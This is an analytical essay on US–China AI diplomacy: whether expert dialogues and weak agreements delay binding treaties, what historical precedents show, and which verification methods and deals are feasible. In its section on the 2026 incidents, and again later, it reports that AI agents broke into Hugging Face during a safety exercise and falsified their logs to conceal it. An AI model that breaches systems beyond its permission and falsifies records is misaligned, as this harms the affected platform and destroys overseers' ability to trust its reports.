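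But other researchers have found that small steps usually do not reduce support for larger ones. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, asked people to reflect on their own environmentally friendly behaviour and then measured their support for climate policy. Reflection rarely lowered support and sometimes raised it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals and not on industry. According to Raimi (2022), critics fear that simple measures divert attention from climate laws at a time when those laws are stalled in the United States. The present situation with AI is similar, because the strong measure is not about to pass.

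### From a carbon tax to a treaty

Weak measures can affect officials, since both the policy graduates and Malhotra's government officials responded to them. An AI treaty, like the carbon tax, would burden the people who had to accept it, while a dialogue, like the default, would impose little burden. If the effect carries over, a senator who knows that American and Chinese experts meet regularly might press the White House a little less to negotiate.

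The effect is likely to be smaller in diplomacy, for three reasons. First, participants in the experiments had just read about the weak measure, whereas few voters have heard of the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings. Any effect would have to come mainly through officials, legislators and activists who follow the subject.

Those people also know that the meetings can't bind anyone. Their position is much like that of the group that learned how little the default would do, and in that group the effect disappeared. American reminders that the nuclear dialogue was no substitute for official talks did not change Beijing's mind, but a reminder can only correct a false sense of progress, not any other reason for refusing.

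The last reason is the most important. The default in the experiments would have changed which electricity people bought, and the companies in Malhotra's study had promised to pollute less. A meeting of experts does nothing comparable, because the participants don't control laboratories or armies. The experiments therefore suggest looking for displacement where somebody with authority has taken a weak step.

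The experiments also recorded people's answers to hypothetical questions minutes after they read the material. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts for years, as it would have to in order to delay a treaty.

### Official talks as the substitute

The presidents' summits, the incident channel and the SI Dialogue are weak steps of that kind, and they are far more visible than any expert meeting. A president can show voters a photograph, a fact sheet and a promise of "guardrails", and a legislator who hears that the two governments are already talking has a reason to wait for the result.

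Kimmel says one motive for empty talks is to "stall the development of binding instruments". He also describes the view of American hawks that China has little incentive to give anything up in direct talks, and that long negotiations protect a status quo it likes. Kimmel himself is more hopeful. He would start a working group with exchanges of information that require little of either side, then move it gradually towards technical and political cooperation, which could become a foundation for something more ambitious. Stalling and gradual progress both begin with the same meeting, so an observer can't tell in the first year which is happening.

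Critics of American AI policy have said that domestic talks delayed regulation. In 2023 the US Senate held nine "insight forums" on AI, closed meetings at which senators heard from company leaders and other experts. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, said afterwards that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" and diverted the momentum for regulation. The forums produced a long list of proposals but no enforceable law. But Congress seldom passes major technology laws, so there may have been little momentum to divert. Kak and Myers West also wanted regulation strongly enough to see delay as deliberate.

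Voluntary promises by companies may add to the problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) assessed 16 companies against 30 indicators based on their 2023 promises to the White House. It notes that a public promise "can give the illusion" of significant action even if the company changes nothing. The White House Accord of September 2026 covers six of the largest American AI companies, which is fairly close to the industry-wide participation that had the strongest effect in Malhotra's experiments. If the accord weakens demand for a domestic law, it also weakens any interest the companies might have in a treaty that would bind their Chinese rivals too.

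Economic theory gives some support to this suspicion. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* mathematically models regulators, companies and activists who can organise boycotts. In the model, the possibility that companies will regulate themselves saves administrative costs but also causes delays, perhaps because an official who thinks the problem may solve itself has a reason to wait before doing the work of making a rule. In the same way, a government that hopes for voluntary restraint from its rival may put off negotiating a treaty, which takes much more work. That hope would be reasonable after a presidential promise, but not after a workshop.

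None of this shows that the official talks have delayed a treaty. The two countries reached no treaty during the long gap in official contact after Geneva. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not led to a ban, but the states that block one there would probably block it in any forum.

Unofficial dialogue could still be partly to blame for a delay, indirectly. If experts helped design the incident channel, and the channel then satisfies people who would otherwise have pressed for binding limits, the experts contributed to the delay as well as to a useful channel. Preventing this kind of delay would mean opposing the channel itself, which few of the people worried about displacement would want to do.

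### What has to exist before an opening

Political openings can be short, and unprepared governments may miss them. The standard example is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in Moscow in ten days that July, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. They could work so fast because governments had argued about a test ban for years, and the United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial ban in August 1962.

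Unofficial experts had worked on the hardest part, telling a secret underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet side disliked the American proposal to send inspectors. Scientists in the Pugwash meetings suggested sealed "black box" seismic detectors instead, and according to Founders Pledge, both John F. Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission credited them with a breakthrough. The treaty did not use the boxes because it did not cover underground tests, but Founders Pledge argues that the idea still helped to move deadlocked discussions forward.

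The same organisation describes dialogue as a hedge against elections. After an administration that favours cooperation loses power, its former officials can join the unofficial meetings and keep working on the details with their foreign counterparts, so that a later government doesn't have to start again. The benefit can take decades to appear. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whom Founders Pledge cites, found that Soviet moderates relied on foreign contacts even for basic figures on the military balance, and that this helped them win policy debates under Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s.

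The time saved by preparation can outweigh the delay caused by dialogue, even in the unfavourable example above, where dialogue lowers the yearly chance that the governments become willing to negotiate from 10% to 8%. Suppose that binding talks need three years to produce a text, and that preparation by experts cuts this to two. To have a text within five years, the governments must become willing within two years without dialogue, which has a 19% chance, or within three years with it, which has a 22% chance. Over ten years, the chance of a text is higher without dialogue, at 52% compared with 49%. So people who think that only the next few years matter should value preparation more, as long as they believe it saves a year.

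Much of the preparation for negotiations doesn't need a dialogue. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presented a treaty proposal that drew on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's own research. He acknowledged that checking compliance would be difficult, particularly telling harmless AI from dangerous AI. Americans can work on that problem alone, but they can't find out alone which inspections a Chinese laboratory would tolerate, and Beijing is likely to distrust a text that only Americans have written. Dialogue mainly adds early knowledge of what the other side will refuse.

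### Ozone and forests

Governments have sometimes moved quickly from a weak agreement to a strong one. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer, a binding treaty that required little beyond research and the exchange of information. It set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that were destroying the ozone. Negotiators had tried and failed to agree on limits, so they adopted a non-binding resolution that called for further work on a protocol and a conference to adopt it, if possible in 1987.

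Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 officials met academics, companies and environmental groups at informal workshops in Rome and Leesburg, Virginia. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later gave the Leesburg meeting much of the credit for easing the deadlock. Formal negotiations began that December. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

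The weak agreement of 1985 did not satisfy the people who wanted limits, and the informal meetings came just before the binding negotiation. Both facts are evidence against the worry that dialogue delays binding talks. But ozone was an unusually easy case. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals and expected to find substitutes, and American producers who feared domestic regulation wanted their foreign competitors to face the same limits. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole also kept up the pressure when a weak treaty might have relieved it.

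By contrast, governments still have no global forest treaty. Several Western governments wanted a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, but developing countries led by Malaysia and India opposed it. The summit instead produced a "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles" on forests. Governments then discussed forests in a series of UN bodies and adopted a second non-binding text in 2007. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argues that states sometimes keep such institutions to hide a failed negotiation and relieve the pressure on governments to do more.

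His argument is the closest thing to a documented case of talks delaying a treaty, but those talks were official. The countries that rejected a treaty in 1992 did so to keep control of their own forests, and they might have kept refusing even if the UN had held no meetings.

The 1963 test ban shows that a binding agreement can relieve pressure too. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, and both superpowers then tested more weapons underground than they had tested in all previous years. A complete ban did not open for signature until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

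The 1985 ozone resolution named a next step and a target year for it, while the forest principles did not commit anyone to negotiate a treaty by any date. On this point, the US–China texts of September 2026 look more like the forest principles, because they set a deadline for another exchange of views but none for deciding whether any part of the dialogue should become binding.

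## What would make both governments willing to be bound?

A serious AI accident that hurt both countries and had an obvious cause would do the most to bring Washington and Beijing into binding talks, though probably only on a duty to report accidents. Limits on training would need several changes at once, including a way to verify them without exposing secrets and, most likely, a different American president. Both governments' attitudes can change. At the start of 2026 they had not held official talks on AI for about 20 months, and by late September they had promised in writing to open an incident channel. But none of the year's alarms led either government to ask for a binding agreement.

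### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview worried the US Treasury partly because models with its hacking abilities could harm banks. Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale and told the industry to prepare (Singer, 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). On 24 April, a Treasury official announced that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing and named threats from non-state actors as one of the subjects.

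Washington never needed China's consent to withhold chips, but Geopolitechs explains why it would want Beijing's cooperation on a model like Mythos. If the United States restricted the model to vetted users and a Chinese company then released an equally capable one to everybody, a criminal gang would use the Chinese model, and no American law could prevent it. Beijing would have the same problem if it restricted a model and an American company released an equivalent.

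The July breach of Hugging Face probably had a smaller effect on policy than its notoriety suggests. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, VOA reported. But in May the Wall Street Journal had already reported that the planned talks might cover models that behave unexpectedly, and American experts were urging their Chinese counterparts to share information about incidents. The breach therefore didn't put the subject on the agenda, though it may have helped prompt the American proposal for an incident channel two months later.

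Trump moved later than his officials. On the morning of the September summit he expected no moves towards guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), and two days later he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He began to talk about joint guardrails only in November, after his party had lost the midterms, so the incidents alone don't explain his shift. Bessent said that month that the need to engage in new areas of risk management would grow as the technology advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). His remark allows for more than the present dialogue but doesn't commit the United States to it.

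Beijing's position changed less because it was already more open to talks. It had agreed to them in 2023 and was still expecting a second round in August 2024. Chinese interest in extreme risks was also growing before Mythos. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Concordia AI figures showing that the number of frontier AI safety papers published in China each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Singer adds that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. The state-linked account's call for fixed reporting rules and a consequence for breaking them is the best sign that the incidents affected thinking close to the Chinese government.

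In about five months, the two governments went from no official contact to one narrow political commitment. The shocks were mild. Nobody is known to have died, and the best-known victims were an AI platform and an Australian government portal, so Beijing suffered no public loss of its own.

### A serious accident in both countries

A worse accident could change minds by ending the argument about whether the danger is real. It would also give leaders a public reason to accept obligations that had previously looked like concessions.

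Chernobyl is the best precedent for an accident leading governments to accept binding rules. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow admitted it two days later, only after Swedish instruments picked up the fallout. By the end of September, governments had negotiated a binding convention that requires members to warn others quickly when radioactive material may cross a border. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it. But the convention did not limit what anyone could build. Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on members reviewing one another's reports. If AI followed the same course, an accident would soon produce a binding duty to warn, but anything stricter would take years longer.

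Covid-19 is a counterexample. It killed people in both countries but did not bring them together. They argued about where the virus had come from, relations got worse, and the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025 without the United States. The origin of the virus has never been settled, unlike the cause and location of the Chernobyl accident, which were soon beyond dispute.

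AI accidents could easily resemble Covid more than Chernobyl. Investigators need an agent's logs to show that it acted by mistake, and the agents at Hugging Face falsified theirs. Someone also has to disclose the accident. Thorbecke reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, sometimes wonders what would have happened if his company had kept quiet. If a Chinese or American laboratory hid a similar failure, the other government would learn nothing from it.

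The accident that would do most to make both governments willing to be bound would be something like a faulty AI agent that stopped payments in Shanghai and New York in the same week, and that engineers in both cities could trace to the same error. In the year after such an event, the chance of binding talks on incident warnings might rise from the 3–8% estimated earlier to about 30%, though the 30% is a guess. An unexplained failure in only one country could lower the chance, because that country might suspect an attack.

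### A change in the gap between the models

A wider American lead in AI seems to make Trump less willing to be bound, but it should make Beijing more willing. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said on the White House lawn in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more. For Beijing, an agreement to advance at the same speed would turn a race it is losing into a tie. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, uses this reasoning to predict that China would accept a joint slowdown.

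A change in the gap between American and Chinese AI that makes one government more willing to be bound tends to make the other less willing. If Chinese models drew level, Washington would lose its main reason to refuse limits, but Beijing would lose its main reason to negotiate for parity. If the American lead grew, Beijing would become more willing and Washington less. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes the same point about the terms of an agreement. Access to American research and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but those are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment, with inspections added.

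The gap is also hard to measure, so each government can believe the figure it prefers. The technical estimates in spring 2026 put the American lead at seven or eight months, while Stanford's AI Index, according to Geopolitechs, put the leading American model only about 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. Trump's "at least a year" is longer than either suggests. Both governments would have to accept a common measure before a narrowing gap could lead them to the same conclusion.

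The effect of a narrowing gap is clearer for the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. Singer expects Chinese models to soon match the hacking abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5. Once they do, Washington will have an interest in how Chinese companies guard their models, regardless of which country is ahead overall.

### Verification that protects secrets

Neither country's laboratories would welcome inspectors who could copy their models, so researchers are looking for ways to check compliance with an agreement without examining the models.

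Both governments might be more willing to be bound if each could check how many chips the other has. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and large data centres' electricity use, and move them to licensed sites that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimates that tracing would find 98.5% of existing chips and that the technology for monitoring the sites would take one to two years to prepare. The blog's writer contributed to the plan and has recommended grants for organisations that work on such technology, so he is not neutral.

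The missing 1.5% amounts to 15,000 chips for every million a country owns, which is 20 times the roughly 750 H100s at which the November export rule requires a licence. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of that relative size would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. It would need less time if researchers found a much more efficient way to train models.

Engineers could also build the check into the chip. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes a secure processor that would monitor the data going in and out of an AI chip, keep the contents confidential, and block any computation that broke the agreed rules. Governments could update the rules later, for example to require a safety test above a certain amount of computing power. Its designers think this is feasible, but Beijing would have to trust the processor.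 In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, which Nvidia denied existed. A chip with a deliberate control mechanism would be harder to defend, unless Chinese engineers had helped design it.

Some evidence suggests that solving verification problems can help bring a stalled agreement into force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974 but left it unratified, and American critics said the United States could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 scientists from each country took instruments to the other's test site and measured a blast there. The two governments signed a new verification protocol in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. Much better relations under Gorbachev also contributed.

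Good verification doesn't create willingness by itself. New START had inspectors and data exchanges that worked for years, and Russia still suspended its participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine. Verification matters most for limits on training, because neither government could accept a promise it couldn't check. It matters much less for a duty to report incidents, and it may never be good enough for weapons. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons face severe political obstacles. He is more hopeful about other areas, and argues that research done now can lower the cost of later agreements and ease the security worries they raise. Outside experts can therefore help improve verification, but they can't do the same for conditions that depend on elections or accidents.

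### A different Washington

The next US presidential election is in November 2028, and a new president would take office in January 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, thinks AI could be the main issue in that campaign. In his group's scenario, the candidates argue over whether to race China or make a deal with it.

Kokotajlo's scenario has little serious American regulation until the two countries agree, which follows the usual argument that the United States can't restrain itself until China does. On a Lawfare podcast in August, he said he might regret writing it that way. He now thinks a deal with Beijing is more likely if the United States has already put a good version of the rules into practice at home. That would answer the Chinese experts who ask why Washington lectures others without a federal law of its own, and it would give American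 negotiators something to offer that they know how to carry out.

The companies have moved a little in this direction. Kokotajlo, who had expected them to resist, told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. A petition is still far from a law, and companies sometimes support a general power that they would fight if it were used on them.

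A new president wouldn't necessarily be more willing to be bound, and a Democrat would have less room than Trump to make concessions to Xi. Any deal would also come late. If a president who took office in January 2029 began negotiating at once, and the treaty moved as fast as New START did, the Senate would vote near the end of 2030. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive that year if nobody slowed down.

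### Chips for safety

In the most obvious bargain, the United States would relax its controls on advanced chips and China would make commitments on AI safety. Each government would get something close to what Singer says it wanted from the Geneva talks. A president could relax the controls without Congress, and could do so in stages as China met its commitments.

Singer thinks Washington should reject such a deal now, as it did in 2024. Thorbecke also opposes it, arguing that cross-border risks shouldn't become bargaining chips. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks that already deal with them.

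Several practical objections seem stronger than the moral one. Washington couldn't verify China's safety measures as easily as Beijing could count the chips it received. If China broke its promise, the United States could stop further sales but could hardly get back the chips already delivered. More chips would also let Chinese laboratories train more powerful models, which the safety commitments are partly meant to control. Trading chips for safety might encourage Beijing to hold back on precautions it would otherwise take for its own sake, so that it had something to offer. And many supporters of the controls regard them as leverage. If China could buy the chips anyway, it would have less to gain from a slowdown.

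Beijing can also bargain over chip rules without promising anything about AI, because its control over mineral exports gives it strong leverage. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times, and it could tighten its controls on rare earths again.

One argument for the bargain is that talks which leave out what Beijing wants most may never get beyond an exchange of views. But the politics are discouraging. In the same CNBC interview in which he announced the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A narrower deal, in which Washington licensed chips only for Chinese data centres that accept monitoring, might withstand the objections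 better. The chips could then help verify an agreement as well as give Beijing a reason to accept it, though Beijing would probably call the arrangement another form of control.

### What the proposed deals would require

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, a story running from the present to 2040 that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction, though one "plausible enough to aim for".

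Both countries would first publicly declare their computing infrastructure. Then, by 2029 in Kimmel's summary, they would pause all new training runs while existing models stayed in use. After long negotiations, they would resume training under what the plan calls Total Research Transparency. Companies would publish their algorithms and training methods and give others access to their models, but would keep the model weights private. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that only serve customers would also stay private. A ceiling on capabilities would rise at the same speed in both countries.

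The plan also provides for the deal's collapse. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, leaving each country's centres exposed to the other's forces. If the deal ended, each side would destroy its own computers before the other could seize them.

Plan A is more convincing about how a deal might work than about whether Washington would want one. Its writers tried to portray China's behavior realistically but assumed that the United States would choose wisely. They also expect the leading AI companies to oppose the plan strongly. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half of an agreement, because it makes computing visible without settling how the two governments would decide anything. Under the plan, if one side dislikes what it sees, "we'll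 talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Negotiators would spend most of their time working out how those talks would reach a decision.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would stop work on superintelligence until developers could do it safely, and would phase in the restrictions. A much shorter proposal, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, asks Trump and Xi to sign a treaty banning the development of unsafe AI. This proposal has the advantage of using an existing channel, but the treaty's effect would depend on how it defined "unsafe".

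| Proposal | What Washington would have to do | What Beijing would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for the incident channel | Make companies report incidents, and accept a consequence for failing to pass on a warning | The same, and keep sending warnings during political disputes |
| Trump–Xi safety treaty | Agree a definition of unsafe AI and pass a law against building it | Agree the same definition and enforce it on its own companies |
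| Plan A | Declare its data centres, halt new training, share research and give up its lead | Declare its data centres, halt new training, admit auditors and place new data centres within American reach |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Ban the largest training runs with no fixed end date | The same, while still behind |

Only the first row asks for things that both governments have already begun to discuss.

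### Which subjects could come first

After incident warnings, the best candidate is a promise to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and criminals. Kimmel's respondents rated these subjects highly, and he would start a working group on them. Such a promise restrains a third party, so neither country falls behind by keeping it. A limit on training, by contrast, changes the two countries' relative position, so each has to ask who gains.

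An agreement to keep dangerous AI from non-state groups would also need less inspection, because each government would police its own companies and neither would have to show the other a model. Security Council Resolution 1540 is a precedent. Since 2004 it has legally bound every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. China and the United States both voted for it, and each country enforces it through its own laws. The Security Council could adopt a similar resolution on AI, which would respect Beijing's preference for the UN.

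The difficulty is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can easily remove the safeguards, so Plan A advises against releasing the most advanced models this way. Chinese companies have built much of their international following on open models. A rule against releasing dangerous ones would therefore hurt them more than it would hurt their American rivals, most of which keep their best models closed. The two governments could agree quickly on a general ban on arming terrorists with AI, but they would find it much harder to agree on which models companies may release.

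Singer would begin with testing, for example by comparing how each country organises "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. He would bar both sides from explaining how they try to extract sensitive data from models, or sharing the specialist knowledge they feed into them in fields such as biology. Exchanges about testing don't need a treaty, but they could produce the shared definition of a dangerous model that a binding rule on misuse would require.

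### Signs that binding talks are on offer

Friendly statements after a summit are poor evidence that a government is willing to be bound, since Trump's went from no guardrails to joint guardrails in eight weeks. Stronger evidence would be both governments putting effort into work that only a negotiation requires.

| Sign | What an observer might see | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating mandate | A joint statement that promises a legally binding text on a named subject by a certain date | Leaders can announce negotiations and never staff them |
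| Named legal and technical delegations | Treaty lawyers from the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, together with people who test models | Technical staff without lawyers would suit an exchange of practices just as well |
| Exchanged draft text | Both sides confirm that they are working from the same document, or someone leaks it | One side may write a draft that it expects the other to refuse |
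| Verification working group | Joint trials of a way to check compliance, with a budget | A group can study the problem for years as a substitute for deciding |

An exchange of draft agreements would be the strongest sign that both governments are willing to be bound. Officials within each government have to settle their own disagreements before they can send a draft, and neither government has visibly done so for AI. A joint trial of a verification method, like the US–Soviet measurements of nuclear tests in 1988, would be nearly as strong a sign because it costs money and exposes each side a little.

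By early December 2026 neither government had announced any of the four, although the results of the 27 November round were still unknown. Their memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, a subject they have discussed since the 1990s, gives some idea of the likely pace. According to CBS News, they agreed in September to sign it. More than two months later they were still trying to finish it.
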